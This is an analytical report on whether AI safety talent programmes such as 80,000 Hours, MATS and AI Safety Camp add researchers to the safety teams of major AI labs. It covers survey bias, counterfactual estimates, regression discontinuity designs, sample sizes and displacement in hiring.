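The charity has also used stricter tests. By 2018 it was grading reported plan changes by how much counterfactual impact it expected from each. In its 2020 review, 80,000 Hours (2020) reported 188 changes that met fixed criteria and a net 11 new "top plan changes", the cases it valued most. It had added 12 and removed an old one that, on review, no longer met its standard. It also published its conclusion that it had caused fewer plan changes in 2018 and 2019 than in 2017 despite a bigger budget, which suggests it was not interested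 only in flattering numbers.

Outsiders cannot check the strict cases, however, because the case studies are confidential. The charity's former head of impact evaluation has said that its most careful measure lagged events by years, took hundreds of hours to compile and relied on judgements that often differed between two raters, or for the same rater on different days. In most cases the charity's own staff had questioned the people concerned, who may have wanted to be kind.

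The job-matching figures from 80,000 Hours depend less on people's accounts of their own careers. 80,000 Hours (2025) knew of 142 people who in 2024 took up opportunities they had found on its job board, and thought the true total could be up to three times as high. It later asked 91 employers about the board and learned of about 181 more placements. According to its *Half-year update*, people who had come through the board made up about 21% of the top candidates at the 45 employers that gave usable answers, which is a substantial share. But the board also lists jobs in areas such as global health and climate change, and some placements are fellowships or volunteer positions, so the totals are far larger than the number of people who joined a lab's safety team.

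The headhunters at 80,000 Hours keep the strictest record of their influence on hiring. Between 2023 and mid-2025 they ran 491 searches for employers and learned of 24 hires (about 5% of searches) in which the search had made some difference. In the 15 most recent cases, the employer had not already been considering the candidate, and the candidate had not applied by another route. This is good evidence that the employer would have missed that person. It doesn't show that the jobs would probably have stayed empty, as 80,000 Hours claims, because the employer might have hired somebody else.

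### Three careers

Bergal asked several people how they came to do their current work, and admits to some cherry-picking in choosing them. One was Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind.

At 14, Nanda read a Harry Potter fan novel by Yudkowsky, which led him to effective altruism and to LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. At 17 or 18 he attended ESPR, a summer camp on clear thinking, and at Cambridge he made friends in the effective altruism group. He still expected to go into finance. In his second year, a call with 80,000 Hours convinced him that he was being too perfectionist and should find out what safety work was like before deciding whether to devote his life to it. Then the pandemic made a master's degree unappealing. He nearly took a job at Jane Street, a trading firm, but chose instead to spend a year on internships at the Future of Humanity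 Institute, DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Anthropic then offered him a job, and he discovered under a mentor there, Chris Olah, that interpretability suited him. He thinks that after this he was almost bound to stay in the field.

Nanda had at least eight influences: a novel, a camp, a student group, a phone call, a pandemic, some internships, a job offer and a mentor. The 2023 survey allowed four. He would have counted towards 80,000 Hours' 20% if he had included the phone call, but not if he had chosen the novel, the student group, the internships and Olah, which would have been just as reasonable.

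80,000 Hours gives itself a larger role in Nanda's career than he gives it. It writes that it connected him to people doing technical safety research and helped him find his internship at the Future of Humanity Institute. Nanda confirms that the introductions helped, but adds that he already knew some of these people and had lacked the initiative to contact them himself. He considers the institute's internship more or less useless in terms of impact, and says that the one at DeepMind did more to make safety research feel like a real career. The two accounts are compatible. The call probably did change what he did next, but he was a Cambridge student who already had friends in the field, and he might have had the same conversation with one of them a year later.

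Gabriel Wu's route from a Harvard dining hall to OpenAI, where he now works on alignment, began with a copy of *The Precipice*. He attended an interpretability bootcamp along the way, which would appear on an alumni list. But he gives much of the credit to older students in Harvard's AI safety group, who noticed him early and kept prodding him to apply for things, including the bootcamp. He doubts he would have been as likely to go without them. Some of a training programme's success may therefore be due to a few undergraduates who encouraged the right person to apply.

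Ethan Perez of Anthropic is one of the eleven mentors whose short MATS biographies mention no talent programme. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, he became interested in AI safety as a computer science undergraduate after coming across the charity's website. He also read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the charity later advised him one to one while he was re-examining his faith and working out what he valued. Counting from the biographies therefore misses at least one mentor who had help from a programme.

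### Who answers the questions

All these sources reach people through the network whose influence they are supposed to measure. Bergal says that the 2023 respondents came from an ad hoc search, partly through organisations that run programmes, and that they may have had Coefficient Giving's grantees in mind because Coefficient Giving was asking. The 2020 advisers chose people who knew effective altruism, and some advisers worked for organisations on the list of 34. Someone who joined Google DeepMind's safety team through an ordinary job advert and had never attended an EA conference was unlikely to receive either questionnaire.

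A survey can overstate the programmes' influence if people with ties to the effective altruist network are over-represented among its respondents. Suppose a safety team has 200 members, 100 with ties to the network and 100 without, and that 60% of those with ties and 10% of those without would name a programme among their top influences. The true figure for the team is 35%. A survey of 80 members with ties and ten without would put it at about 54%, even if everyone answered honestly.

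Surveys of different groups have in fact given very different figures for 80,000 Hours:

| Survey | Who answered | What they said of 80,000 Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2023 | People in or near catastrophic-risk work | One of the top four influences on their career | 20% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | Effective altruists in general | Among the largest influences on their ability to do good | 34% |
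| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | Its own users | The most influential EA-related resource for their career | 61% |

The questions differ, and the last one left out families, teachers and everything else unrelated to effective altruism. Even so, the way respondents were recruited must explain a lot of the gap. 80,000 Hours promoted the 2022 survey in its newsletter and on its podcast, emailed everyone it had advised, and wrote to people it had already recorded as successes. Three in five respondents had heard of effective altruism before they came across the charity, so 80,000 Hours was often not the starting point even for its own users.

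None of the headline figures separates lab staff from other respondents, and the overall percentage puts no useful limit on the share among lab staff. Suppose 50 of the 329 people in the 2023 survey worked at labs. About 197 respondents named a programme that the team funded, and those 197 could include anywhere from none to all 50 of the lab employees. The true number is presumably far from both extremes, but only Coefficient Giving can say what it is. It could publish the figure for lab employees as a group without identifying anyone.

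The surveys also miss most people for whom the programmes did not work. Rose describes the 2020 data as mainly success stories, with little about people who started towards this kind of work and then turned away. If a student group inspired one future safety researcher and put off three others, the results would probably include only the researcher.

### What people can know about their own careers

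Even a perfectly representative sample would rely on people's own accounts of their lives. The funder looked closely at 50 of the 2020 responses and found that about a fifth were inconsistent. These respondents named an organisation, work or forum among the most important factors in their lives, but when they chose from a list later in the same questionnaire, they picked something they had not named before instead. Because some people's answers changed within a few hours, respondents' rankings of events from five years earlier deserve only modest trust.

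People may name a programme as one of their four main influences even if they would have entered the field without it, so a list of top influences does not show how much difference each one made. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a career grant and a fellowship were very important to his path, but that he would probably have entered the field without them, only more slowly. His colleague Catherine Brewer guessed that her friends at Oxford had brought forward her serious interest in AI safety by about six months. Marius Hobbhahn, by contrast, is certain that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS.

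The 2020 questionnaire asked whether some other event might have had a similar effect, but none of the four measures uses the answers. They would have been useful, though hardly decisive. Hazell knows what the fellowship did for him, but he can only guess what he would have done without it. The careers of people who narrowly missed a place are better evidence of that than a successful applicant's memories.

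The surveys' ranking of programmes is more believable than the score for any one of them, because a wish to please the funder, or a sample full of effective altruists, would tend to raise the figures for university groups, 80,000 Hours and conferences together. Before the 2020 survey, Coefficient Giving had thought that a few efforts might matter more than 100 times as much as the rest. The survey found influence spread more evenly, with the highest-scoring item on the list earning about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest.

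The answers also suggest that the programmes had some influence. In 2023, nearly 200 people named a programme or organisation that the team was funding as one of their four main influences, without seeing its name on a list. Even if only half of them were right about what influenced them, that is about 100 careers in a field that was then quite small. It is unknown how many of those people joined a safety team at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or how many would have done so anyway.

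## Whether the person would have arrived anyway

Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people and 70 of them have jobs in AI safety 18 months later. If 50 of the 100 would have had such jobs anyway, the programme effect is 20 jobs and the other 50 are a selection effect. An alumni list gives only the 70, so an evaluator has to estimate the 50 from similar people who did not take part.

The estimate depends heavily on whom the fellows are compared with. Suppose the fellowship also rejected 900 applicants, 20% of whom now work in AI safety. The fellows' rate of 70% is 50 percentage points higher, but 30 of those points are there because the programme admitted the stronger applicants. Comparing fellows with everyone the programme rejected would credit it with 50 jobs, when it produced 20.

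### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), by an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, audits what 17 of them had published about their results. The 17 include MATS, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, ERA and Anthropic's fellows programme.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
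| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |

Programmes that addressed what would have happened without them relied on their participants' opinions. According to Thomas-Walters, all 17 score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they could have followed up the people they narrowly turned down. Clay already has a dataset of fellowship alumni to compare those people with, which he presents in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. He asked there for collaborators to work out the fellowships' counterfactual impact, but Thomas-Walters knows of nobody who has done it.

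Several of the published figures are also hard to interpret. BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define such roles or say how many graduates it counted. LASR Labs, a small research programme, says that 90% of its alumni are in AI safety or security, but gives this figure only in recruitment posts. Thomas-Walters noticed that the best-funded programmes tended to share the fewest details. Kidd, now the chief executive of MATS, replied that AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that well-funded programmes had less reason to do so. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results, so outsiders cannot check whether they include a comparison group.

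No programme appears to have published a comparison since the audit. ML4Good, which trains newcomers to AI safety and was not among the 17, came closest. The audit prompted it to release an impact assessment with a response rate and a cost per outcome, and it plans to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. MATS is working on an updated impact analysis. The programmes may still work, but without a comparison, a fellowship with a 70% placement rate could have raised its fellows' chances of placement by anything from zero to 70 percentage points.

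### What MATS alumni think would have happened

Both sides draw evidence from MATS's 2024 survey of 72 alumni. In it, 78% said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But 30% said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was then $4,800 a month.

The 78% is weaker support for the programme than it looks. MATS pooled "possibly" with "probably", and an alumnus who thought there was a one-in-five chance that a paper would not exist without the programme could fairly have answered "possibly". The question was also about publications, most commonly posts on the LessWrong forum. A paper written with a mentor during a MATS summer would not exist in that form without MATS, but its author might have written a different one elsewhere and joined the same lab a year later.

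Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. One alumnus, who had organised two conferences, ticked that the conferences probably would not have happened otherwise, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. The answers may have referred to different conferences. Either way, because respondents could tick all three, the survey results cannot show whether a programme changes careers or brings them forward.

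Thomas-Walters thinks the 30% may be the most significant finding in the survey. In her view, people keen enough to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field without one, so MATS may be mistaking how well it selects people for the effect it has on them. This is plausible but not conclusive. Someone who would give up several thousand dollars a month to attend must also think the programme offers something they could not easily get elsewhere. Their answer is good evidence that they are motivated, but they might still have lacked a mentor without the programme.

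Alumni's accounts of how MATS helped them are more informative. In its 2024 survey, MATS asked about job applications that had got past the first interview, and only 8% said the programme had contributed nothing. Of the 123 alumni who answered a later survey in the third quarter of 2025, 32 credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, which is true if CVs, connections and references are added together, although skills were the most common single answer. A reference can get someone hired who would otherwise have been rejected, so it counts as an effect on that person even if they learned nothing.

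The effects were mixed. One respondent in 2024 would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that doing so was a good thing. Another left feeling out of place in the AI safety community and became less involved. Kidd names Sara Price of Anthropic as someone who was hired because of MATS.

### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people into project teams under a research mentor for a few weeks. It is the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. In its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research tries to estimate how many participants became safety researchers who would not have done so without the camp.

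Arb Research traced 101 people from three online camps. Of these, 21 (20.8%) had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project or anything that grew out of it. Excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course. In Arb's survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the other 225 participants, the share is 1.6%. Arb settled on an estimate of 5–10% and gave that range a 70% chance of being right.

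The method compares people with their own past, so it cannot show what they would have done next without the camp. Arb Research acknowledges that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and may not have needed it. Excluding experienced researchers could bias the result the other way, because the camp may have moved some of them from ordinary AI research to safety. Eight people out of 101 is also a small number, so even without these biases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

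Holton and Yagudin, who assessed the camp, disclose that both of Arb's directors had attended it, though Holton led the work independently. They give one of the directors as their example of a typical researcher the camp produced. Holton expected that almost everyone at the camp had already been heading for AI safety, and was surprised to find several clear exceptions.

Fabien Roger, whom Arb Research presents as typical of the eight, now works at Anthropic. Michael Pokorny moved from a software job at Google to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Arb Research thinks the camp probably played a smaller part in his career. Counting Roger, Price and Perez, at least three of the eleven Anthropic mentors had help from a programme that their biographies leave out.

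The camp spent $12,000 to $30,000 for each additional researcher, by Arb Research's middle estimates. Grants that paid people to train themselves averaged $53,000 a year. If only half of the people Arb counted had changed course because of the camp, the cost per researcher would double, and the upper estimate would be slightly above the average grant for a year.

We cannot assume that a rate of 5–10% also applies to MATS, which takes people at a later stage. MATS expects to speed up many careers that were already under way, and it spends far more on each person.

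### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Thomas-Walters proposes a better test, a regression discontinuity design. It would compare applicants just above a programme's cut-off with those just below it, who are nearly identical except that the programme accepted the first group and rejected the second.

1. The evaluator chooses the outcome. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. For the question about the labs, the evaluator would add a job on a safety team at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.
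2. The programme supplies each applicant's score and the decision it made. Applicants gave their details in order to be considered for a place, so the programme needs their fresh consent or a documented legal basis for reusing the data, and the evaluator should work without names where possible.
3. Someone looks up where the applicants near the line now work, using professional profiles and conference proceedings. This avoids depending on who answers a survey.
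4. The evaluator plots the share of people in safety jobs against the application score, and fits a separate trend on each side of the admission line.
5. The size of the jump between the two trends at the line is the estimated effect.

In a hypothetical programme, 10% of the weakest applicants end up in safety jobs, and the share rises steadily to 45% just below the admission cutoff. Just above the cutoff it is 60%, and among the strongest fellows it is 75%. The steady rise on each side reflects differences between applicants. Those differences can't explain the 15-point jump at the cutoff, because people ranked one place apart should be much alike.

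There is some evidence that applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed out are alike. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating hardly moved, but individual ratings typically shifted by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and the two people who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from applications accounted for about 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three successive cohorts. These figures probably understate how much can be learned from an application, since they cover only people who got in, whose applications were all strong. MATS also found in three cohorts that a coding test predicted who got a place but not how highly mentors rated them.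 One of two equally promising applicants could therefore have been rejected because of a test that had little to do with research.

As noted in the discussion of the audit, a programme could run a retrospective study privately and release the results only if they were flattering. One remedy is to publish the outcome definitions and analysis plan before anyone sees the data. Another is to have someone classify the jobs without knowing who was admitted. Most fellows list the fellowship on the same profile as their job, so a colleague would have to remove that entry first.

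### How many people the study needs

Small studies of this kind are close to useless. Suppose that 45% of near-misses and 60% of barely admitted fellows work in AI safety after 18 months. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. The number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

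where a is 0.45, b is 0.60 and m is their average, 0.525. The two constants correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The expression in brackets comes to about 1.97, its square is 3.89, and dividing by 0.0225 gives 173.

For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. Even if the two groups were otherwise identical, comparing them could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more. A programme with 60 people in each group would miss a real 15-point effect more than half the time. If it then reported "no significant difference", readers might conclude that the fellowship did nothing, when the study was too small to tell. The evaluator should report the range of effects that the data allow.

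The 173 also assumes that a lottery decided who got in. A discontinuity design needs more people because admission depends on score, which makes it hard to separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. The World Bank's *Development Impact* blog says the sample must be 2.75 times as large if scores follow a bell curve centred on the cut-off, and 4 times if they are evenly spread. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, a methods report for the US education department, puts the multiplier at 3 to 4. Mathematica's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, which uses data from four published studies, puts it at 9 to 17, mainly because the evaluator has to discard people whose scores are too far from the cut-off.

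| Design | Multiplier | People in each group | MATS cohorts of 120 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 1 | 173 | 2 |
| Discontinuity, bell-curve scores | 2.75 | 476 | 4 |
| Discontinuity, evenly spread scores | 4 | 692 | 6 |
| Discontinuity, lower estimate from practice | 9 | 1,557 | 13 |
| Discontinuity, upper estimate from practice | 17 | 2,941 | 25 |

MATS had 631 alumni in late summer 2026, so it could meet the requirement only under the most favourable assumption. Jobs at the three labs are harder still to study because they are rarer. If the fellowship doubled the share of people who go on to work on those safety teams from 5% to 10%, a study would need 435 people in each group to detect the change, even if places were assigned by lottery.

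Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling data from several programmes. She cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026, which would be enough for all but the most demanding row of the table. The result would be an average, which could hide one excellent programme among several that make little difference. If the programmes won't cooperate, she suggests comparing fellows with near-misses directly, without estimating the jump. At MATS, three intakes like summer 2026, about a year's worth, would provide 189 people from the waiting lists. The evaluator should match them with the lowest-ranked fellows, since including the strongest ones would bring back the selection effect.

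### Where the admission line falls at MATS

The design needs a clear cut-off, and MATS has several blurred ones. Even the language-model score that decided which 600 or so applicants reached the mentors in summer 2026 is unsuitable, because mentors hardly ever ranked the applicants who only just cleared it. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off both had almost no chance of a fellowship, so there is no jump in participation from which to measure the programme's effect.

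A few people also got past that cutoff by other routes. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked about 11% of the applicants who advanced because the language model had recommended them for a particular research stream, compared with about 19% of those who advanced normally. Neel Nanda selects his own trainees, and 14 of the 23 had not passed the scoring stage.

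The relevant cutoff is within each stream's ranking, between the last person to receive an offer and the first on the waiting list. An evaluator would have to combine many short rankings, each made by mentors with their own idea of a good researcher. This is feasible, but further from the textbook case than a single exam score would be. The summer 2026 cohort has the most consistent scores because it was the first to have a fully centralised review. Its offers had gone out by May 2026, so its 18-month outcomes will not be available until late 2027.

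Near-misses also tend to reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, against 6.2% of newcomers. Some people in the comparison group will become fellows within the 18 months, and others will join a different fellowship. If a quarter of the near-misses did an equally useful fellowship, a true effect of 15 points would show up as about 11, and the study would need nearly 80% more people. Dividing the observed gap by the difference in participation, here 0.75, corrects the estimate but does not recover the lost precision.

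The programmes could together have a large effect on the labs' safety teams even if each has a small effect on its own. If someone rejected by MATS would join a similar fellowship instead, MATS makes little difference to that person, and the same is true of the other fellowship if the people it rejects would join MATS. To estimate the joint effect, an evaluator would have to compare fellows with people who did no programme at all, and those people are less like the fellows.

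Rejection may also discourage applicants. Kidd calls it deeply unfortunate if people abandon AI safety because they cannot break into the field. If rejection makes some applicants give up, the gap between fellows and near-misses overstates how much the fellowship helped, because it includes the harm from rejections that would not have happened without the programme.

Some talent programmes, such as websites and student groups that anyone can join, have no admissions cutoff. Respondents to the 2023 survey named university groups and 80,000 Hours most often, so the design cannot test much of the influence they reported.

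### The few fellows who matter most

A more basic objection is that a study of applicants near the admission cutoff could miss the few participants who account for most of a programme's impact. In the discussion of the audit, an organiser who has worked with ML4Good agreed that the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates for a course are much alike, but said that courses run mostly for the sake of the best three participants, who often achieve more than the other twelve combined. MATS staff similarly found it plausible that between one and five fellows accounted for most of the impact of the summer 2023 programme.

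Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have found a job in AI safety without a fellowship. They may do the most good over their careers and still owe the programme the least. She concedes that a threshold study does not give the average effect on a cohort. Such a study helps a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but is less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

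Her reply is convincing about whether a person arrives, but less so about what they do afterwards. A brilliant applicant might have reached Anthropic anyway and still have become a much better researcher under a particular mentor. The objection also assumes that organisers can tell in advance who the best fellows will be, and the evidence on that is poor. If the best fellows are scattered through the ranking, as the second look at the 60 junior researchers suggests, some of them will be close to the admission cutoff, and a large enough study would include them. The ML4Good organiser, however, could recall nobody from the bottom tenth of those admitted who finished in the top tenth. Neither source is strong enough to settle how well organisers can predict who will do best.

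Differences in ability between hires matter less when counting the people on a safety team than when judging the team's work, because each person counts once, however able they are.

### Whether to hold a lottery

A lottery among strong applicants would remove most of these difficulties, because chance alone would decide who became a fellow and who joined the comparison group. In the discussion of the audit, someone with experience of global health research suggested that MATS try this for one intake.

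Kidd had three objections. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks every cohort counts and slightly worse fellows could waste the most valuable mentors' time. MATS also cannot make mentors take fellows they did not choose, because mentors volunteer and strong ones seem much scarcer than strong fellows. The outcomes he cares about most, such as new organisations and leading roles, usually take six to 18 months to appear, which he considers a long wait.

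The second objection is a real obstacle, but the first is harder to reconcile with MATS's own data. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four cohorts, and in its analysis of the selection process MATS warns against expecting changes there to improve quality much. If more careful selection would raise quality so little, drawing lots among candidates near the cutoff would probably lower it little too. A mentor could name four acceptable candidates for two places, and two of them could be picked at random. That would respect the mentor's judgement, although with two places per mentor it might take several rounds to reach 173 people in each group.

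Participants in the discussion also disagreed about whether a lottery would be fair. Some felt it would be harsh for the best applicant in a round to lose a place at random. Others thought a lottery could be fairer than treating a noisy ranking as exact, provided applicants knew the rules beforehand.

A study of past decisions would avoid all these objections. Someone would have to export the scores and look up several hundred people's careers. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, MATS would not have to randomise anything, ask a mentor to accept someone or make any cohort worse.

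### Measuring the years gained

Thomas-Walters and Kidd disagree partly about what a programme is for. Kidd says that MATS mainly tries to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that he does not expect every hire to depend on it. Without MATS, he said, a typical fellow would realistically apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. On this view, many would still enter the field, but later and with less help.

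Acceleration can be measured with the same data, provided that the evaluator records when each person started their first safety job. Thomas-Walters welcomed this, since a starting date is visible from outside and is more precise than an alumnus's guess. For each month after the decision, the evaluator works out what share of each group is in a safety job. Adding up the monthly gaps gives the average time gained per fellow. Here is an invented example:

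| Time since the decision | Fellows in safety jobs | Near-misses in safety jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 12 months | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
| 18 months | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| 24 months | 62% | 55% | 7 points |
| 36 months | 65% | 65% | 0 points |

If the gap starts at zero and changes steadily between these dates, it adds up to about 3.6 months per fellow, or 36 years of extra safety work from a cohort of 120. An evaluator who stopped at 18 months would see a 15-point gap and might conclude that the programme had permanently added 18 researchers. Over ten-year careers, that would be 180 years of work, five times the true figure.

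Eighteen months is therefore too early for a final answer, particularly at MATS, where a fellow who takes the full twelve-month extension will have finished only a few months before the measurement. If the evaluator counts the fellowship itself as a safety job, much of the early gap between fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place will come from the fellowship. Following both groups for three to five years, as participants in the discussion suggested, would show whether those applicants catch up.

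The value of 3.6 months depends on how much time is left. Those months are 1% of a thirty-year career. If Kidd is right about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and only the next five years of safety research will matter, they are 6% of the time in which that person could contribute.

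## Whether the job would have been filled as well by someone else

If a lab has ten safety posts and 50 applicants who could do the work well, training another applicant affects who gets the jobs, but the lab still hires ten people. A study that compares fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place on the programme cannot detect this displacement, because it doesn't track who would otherwise have filled each post. It can also overstate the programme's effect. If a fellow and a near-miss applicant compete for the last job on a team and the fellow gets it, the study counts one more job for the fellows than for the near-miss group, even though the team is no larger than it would have been.

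### What a lab gains from one hire

The gain depends on how good the runner-up was, and on whether the lab would have hired anyone at all. Let q be the value of a year's work by the person hired, r the value of a year's work by the next-best candidate, and e the chance that the lab would otherwise have had nobody in the post. Then

gain = q − (1 − e) × r

Setting q to 1 gives these results:

| Chance that the lab would otherwise have had nobody in the post | Gain if the runner-up is 90% as good | Gain if the runner-up is 60% as good |
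|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the runner-up is nearly as good as the person hired, raising the chance that the post would otherwise have stayed empty from zero to a quarter more than triples the gain from the hire. Evidence about whether posts would have stayed empty is therefore more useful than fine judgements about which of two candidates is the better researcher.

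When many people apply for a job, the runner-up tends to be close in ability to the person hired. If ability follows a bell curve and the lab ranks people perfectly, the best of ten applicants will on average be 0.54 standard deviations ahead of the second, and the best of 100 will be 0.36 ahead. If the lab's assessments instead have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, the lead of 0.36 shrinks to 0.18. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of what organisations in the field had written about hiring, notes that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately. But ability may not follow a bell curve. If a few researchers produce most of the valuable results, the best candidate could be far ahead of the second, though the lab would still have to recognise them.

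The effect of a hire also depends on what the runner-up does instead. If Anthropic's second choice joins OpenAI's safety team, and OpenAI's second choice takes a job at a nonprofit, the gain is at the nonprofit, and a count of Anthropic's staff won't include it. If the last person in the chain leaves AI safety, the field is no bigger than before.

Supporters of the programmes can fairly point out that the next-best candidate is often another fellow. Suppose ten posts attract 20 strong applicants, 15 of whom did a fellowship. If one of those fellows had not applied, the lab could still fill every post with a strong applicant, but if all 15 had not applied, it would have only five strong applicants for the ten posts. Displacement can therefore be almost complete for each fellow but much smaller for the programmes as a group. But the group calculation assumes that none of the 15 would have applied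 without a fellowship, and no programme has published the comparison that would test this.

### When a good applicant adds a post

A hire is least likely to have taken a job from someone else where the lab would have left the post open for months rather than lower its standard. Fellowship organisers also seem to leave places empty rather than lower theirs. Żurek finds that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and many take fewer people than they have room for.

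Budgets can also grow when good people apply, because a manager who meets an outstanding candidate can ask for another post. Farquhar and Shah write that Google DeepMind's safety team wants to hire excellent people and then adapt the team to them, which suggests that hiring depends more on whether candidates meet a standard than on a fixed number of vacancies.

Programmes that teach rare skills are also less likely to displace other candidates. According to Żurek, nearly half of the AI lab positions on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security skills, but very few talent programmes teach them. Training security specialists would probably displace fewer people than training more interpretability researchers.

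Hiring someone who can supervise others may create several more posts. When MATS studied hiring needs in 2024, one of its researchers estimated that each new manager made it possible to hire five to ten more junior staff. If a lab has money and good junior applicants but nobody to supervise them, another such applicant adds nothing, but another manager could let it hire five more.

### Two rounds of interviews with employers

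In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders, funders and other specialists about the people they needed. The labs' safety teams most wanted experienced researchers who could design and run experiments quickly, because they had a long backlog. Many interviewees said they wanted something like "50 more" of these researchers, with ten managers and one or two people to think up new lines of research.

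That suggests a real shortage, but wanting 50 researchers does not mean having the budget to hire them. MATS itself thought that teams could not absorb them because they lacked managers and, to a lesser extent, money. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team responded that the team considered managers its most important vacancy and was struggling to fill the role. Another reader complained that asking organisations how many original thinkers they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

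MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and by then the main finding was a shortage of supervisors. Interviewees described many talented junior people entering the field and too few senior ones to train them. Because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, organisations chose candidates who could work almost unsupervised from the start. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

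The interviews also showed that the labs separate research staff, who test new safety ideas, from implementation staff, who build those ideas into products without making a model worse at, say, coding or following instructions. Former fellows have a better chance of getting the research jobs. The labs fill implementation jobs largely from their existing engineers, who already know the company's systems. If no fellow applied for an implementation job, the lab would probably move someone from another team, so displacement in these jobs should be high.

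MATS describes its findings as impressions and does not give separate results for the three labs. It also raises money to train people for these employers, so it has an interest in finding a shortage. Its finding that the shortage is mainly of experienced people is more believable because it is awkward for MATS, most of whose fellows are early in their careers. MATS's advertisement for winter 2027 still called reducing the risks of powerful AI one of the world's most "talent-constrained challenges", which fits its interviews only if "talent" mainly means experienced people.

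Żurek's estimate of supply also suggests that the labs are unlikely to be short of junior applicants in general. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, five to seven times the roughly 370 safety staff at the three labs in Olson's tally. If the labs doubled their safety staff in a year and gave every new post to one of that year's fellows, they would have jobs for only 15% to 19% of the fellows. The competition is less severe than this suggests, because some people do two fellowships and many want to work elsewhere. Żurek warns that her review relies heavily on what a few organisations publish, especially MATS, so it only partly corroborates MATS's interviews.

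### What the labs reveal about their vacancies

Vacancy records would be better evidence than opinions. If a lab advertised a safety post, interviewed widely and left it open for nine months, one more good applicant would probably have added a researcher. If it had 400 applicants and filled the post in five weeks, one more would have added little. None of the three labs appears to publish how many people apply for each safety post or how long these posts stay open.

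Google DeepMind has given the most detail. Its safety team wrote in a February 2025 recruitment notice that people were by far its scarcest resource. Rohin Shah estimated that increasing staff by up to 25% would have about ten times as much impact as increasing computing power by the same percentage. Beyond that, an extra person could make the team worse if it grew too fast. The team also warned in the notice that it would probably hold no other public hiring round that year.

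A team can be short of people because good candidates are scarce or because the company gives it few posts. If a team wants more staff but recruits publicly once a year, a lack of posts seems the likelier reason, although the time researchers spend interviewing and Shah's worry about growing too fast may also explain it. By July 2026 the team was hiring in every area of its work. According to Farquhar and Shah, only a fairly small number of applicants reach the main interviews and a very small number reach the last stage. The process usually takes at least a couple of months. They give no totals, so a strict standard or a shortage of posts could explain equally well why so few get through.

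Public job adverts suggest that few openings suit recent fellows. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations in June. Only 6%, about four roles, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. Most of the other titles did not indicate seniority, and organisations fill some jobs without advertising them, so the true share of junior openings could be higher or lower. The early-career share was almost the same on Anthropic's job board, though most of the roles there are not safety work.

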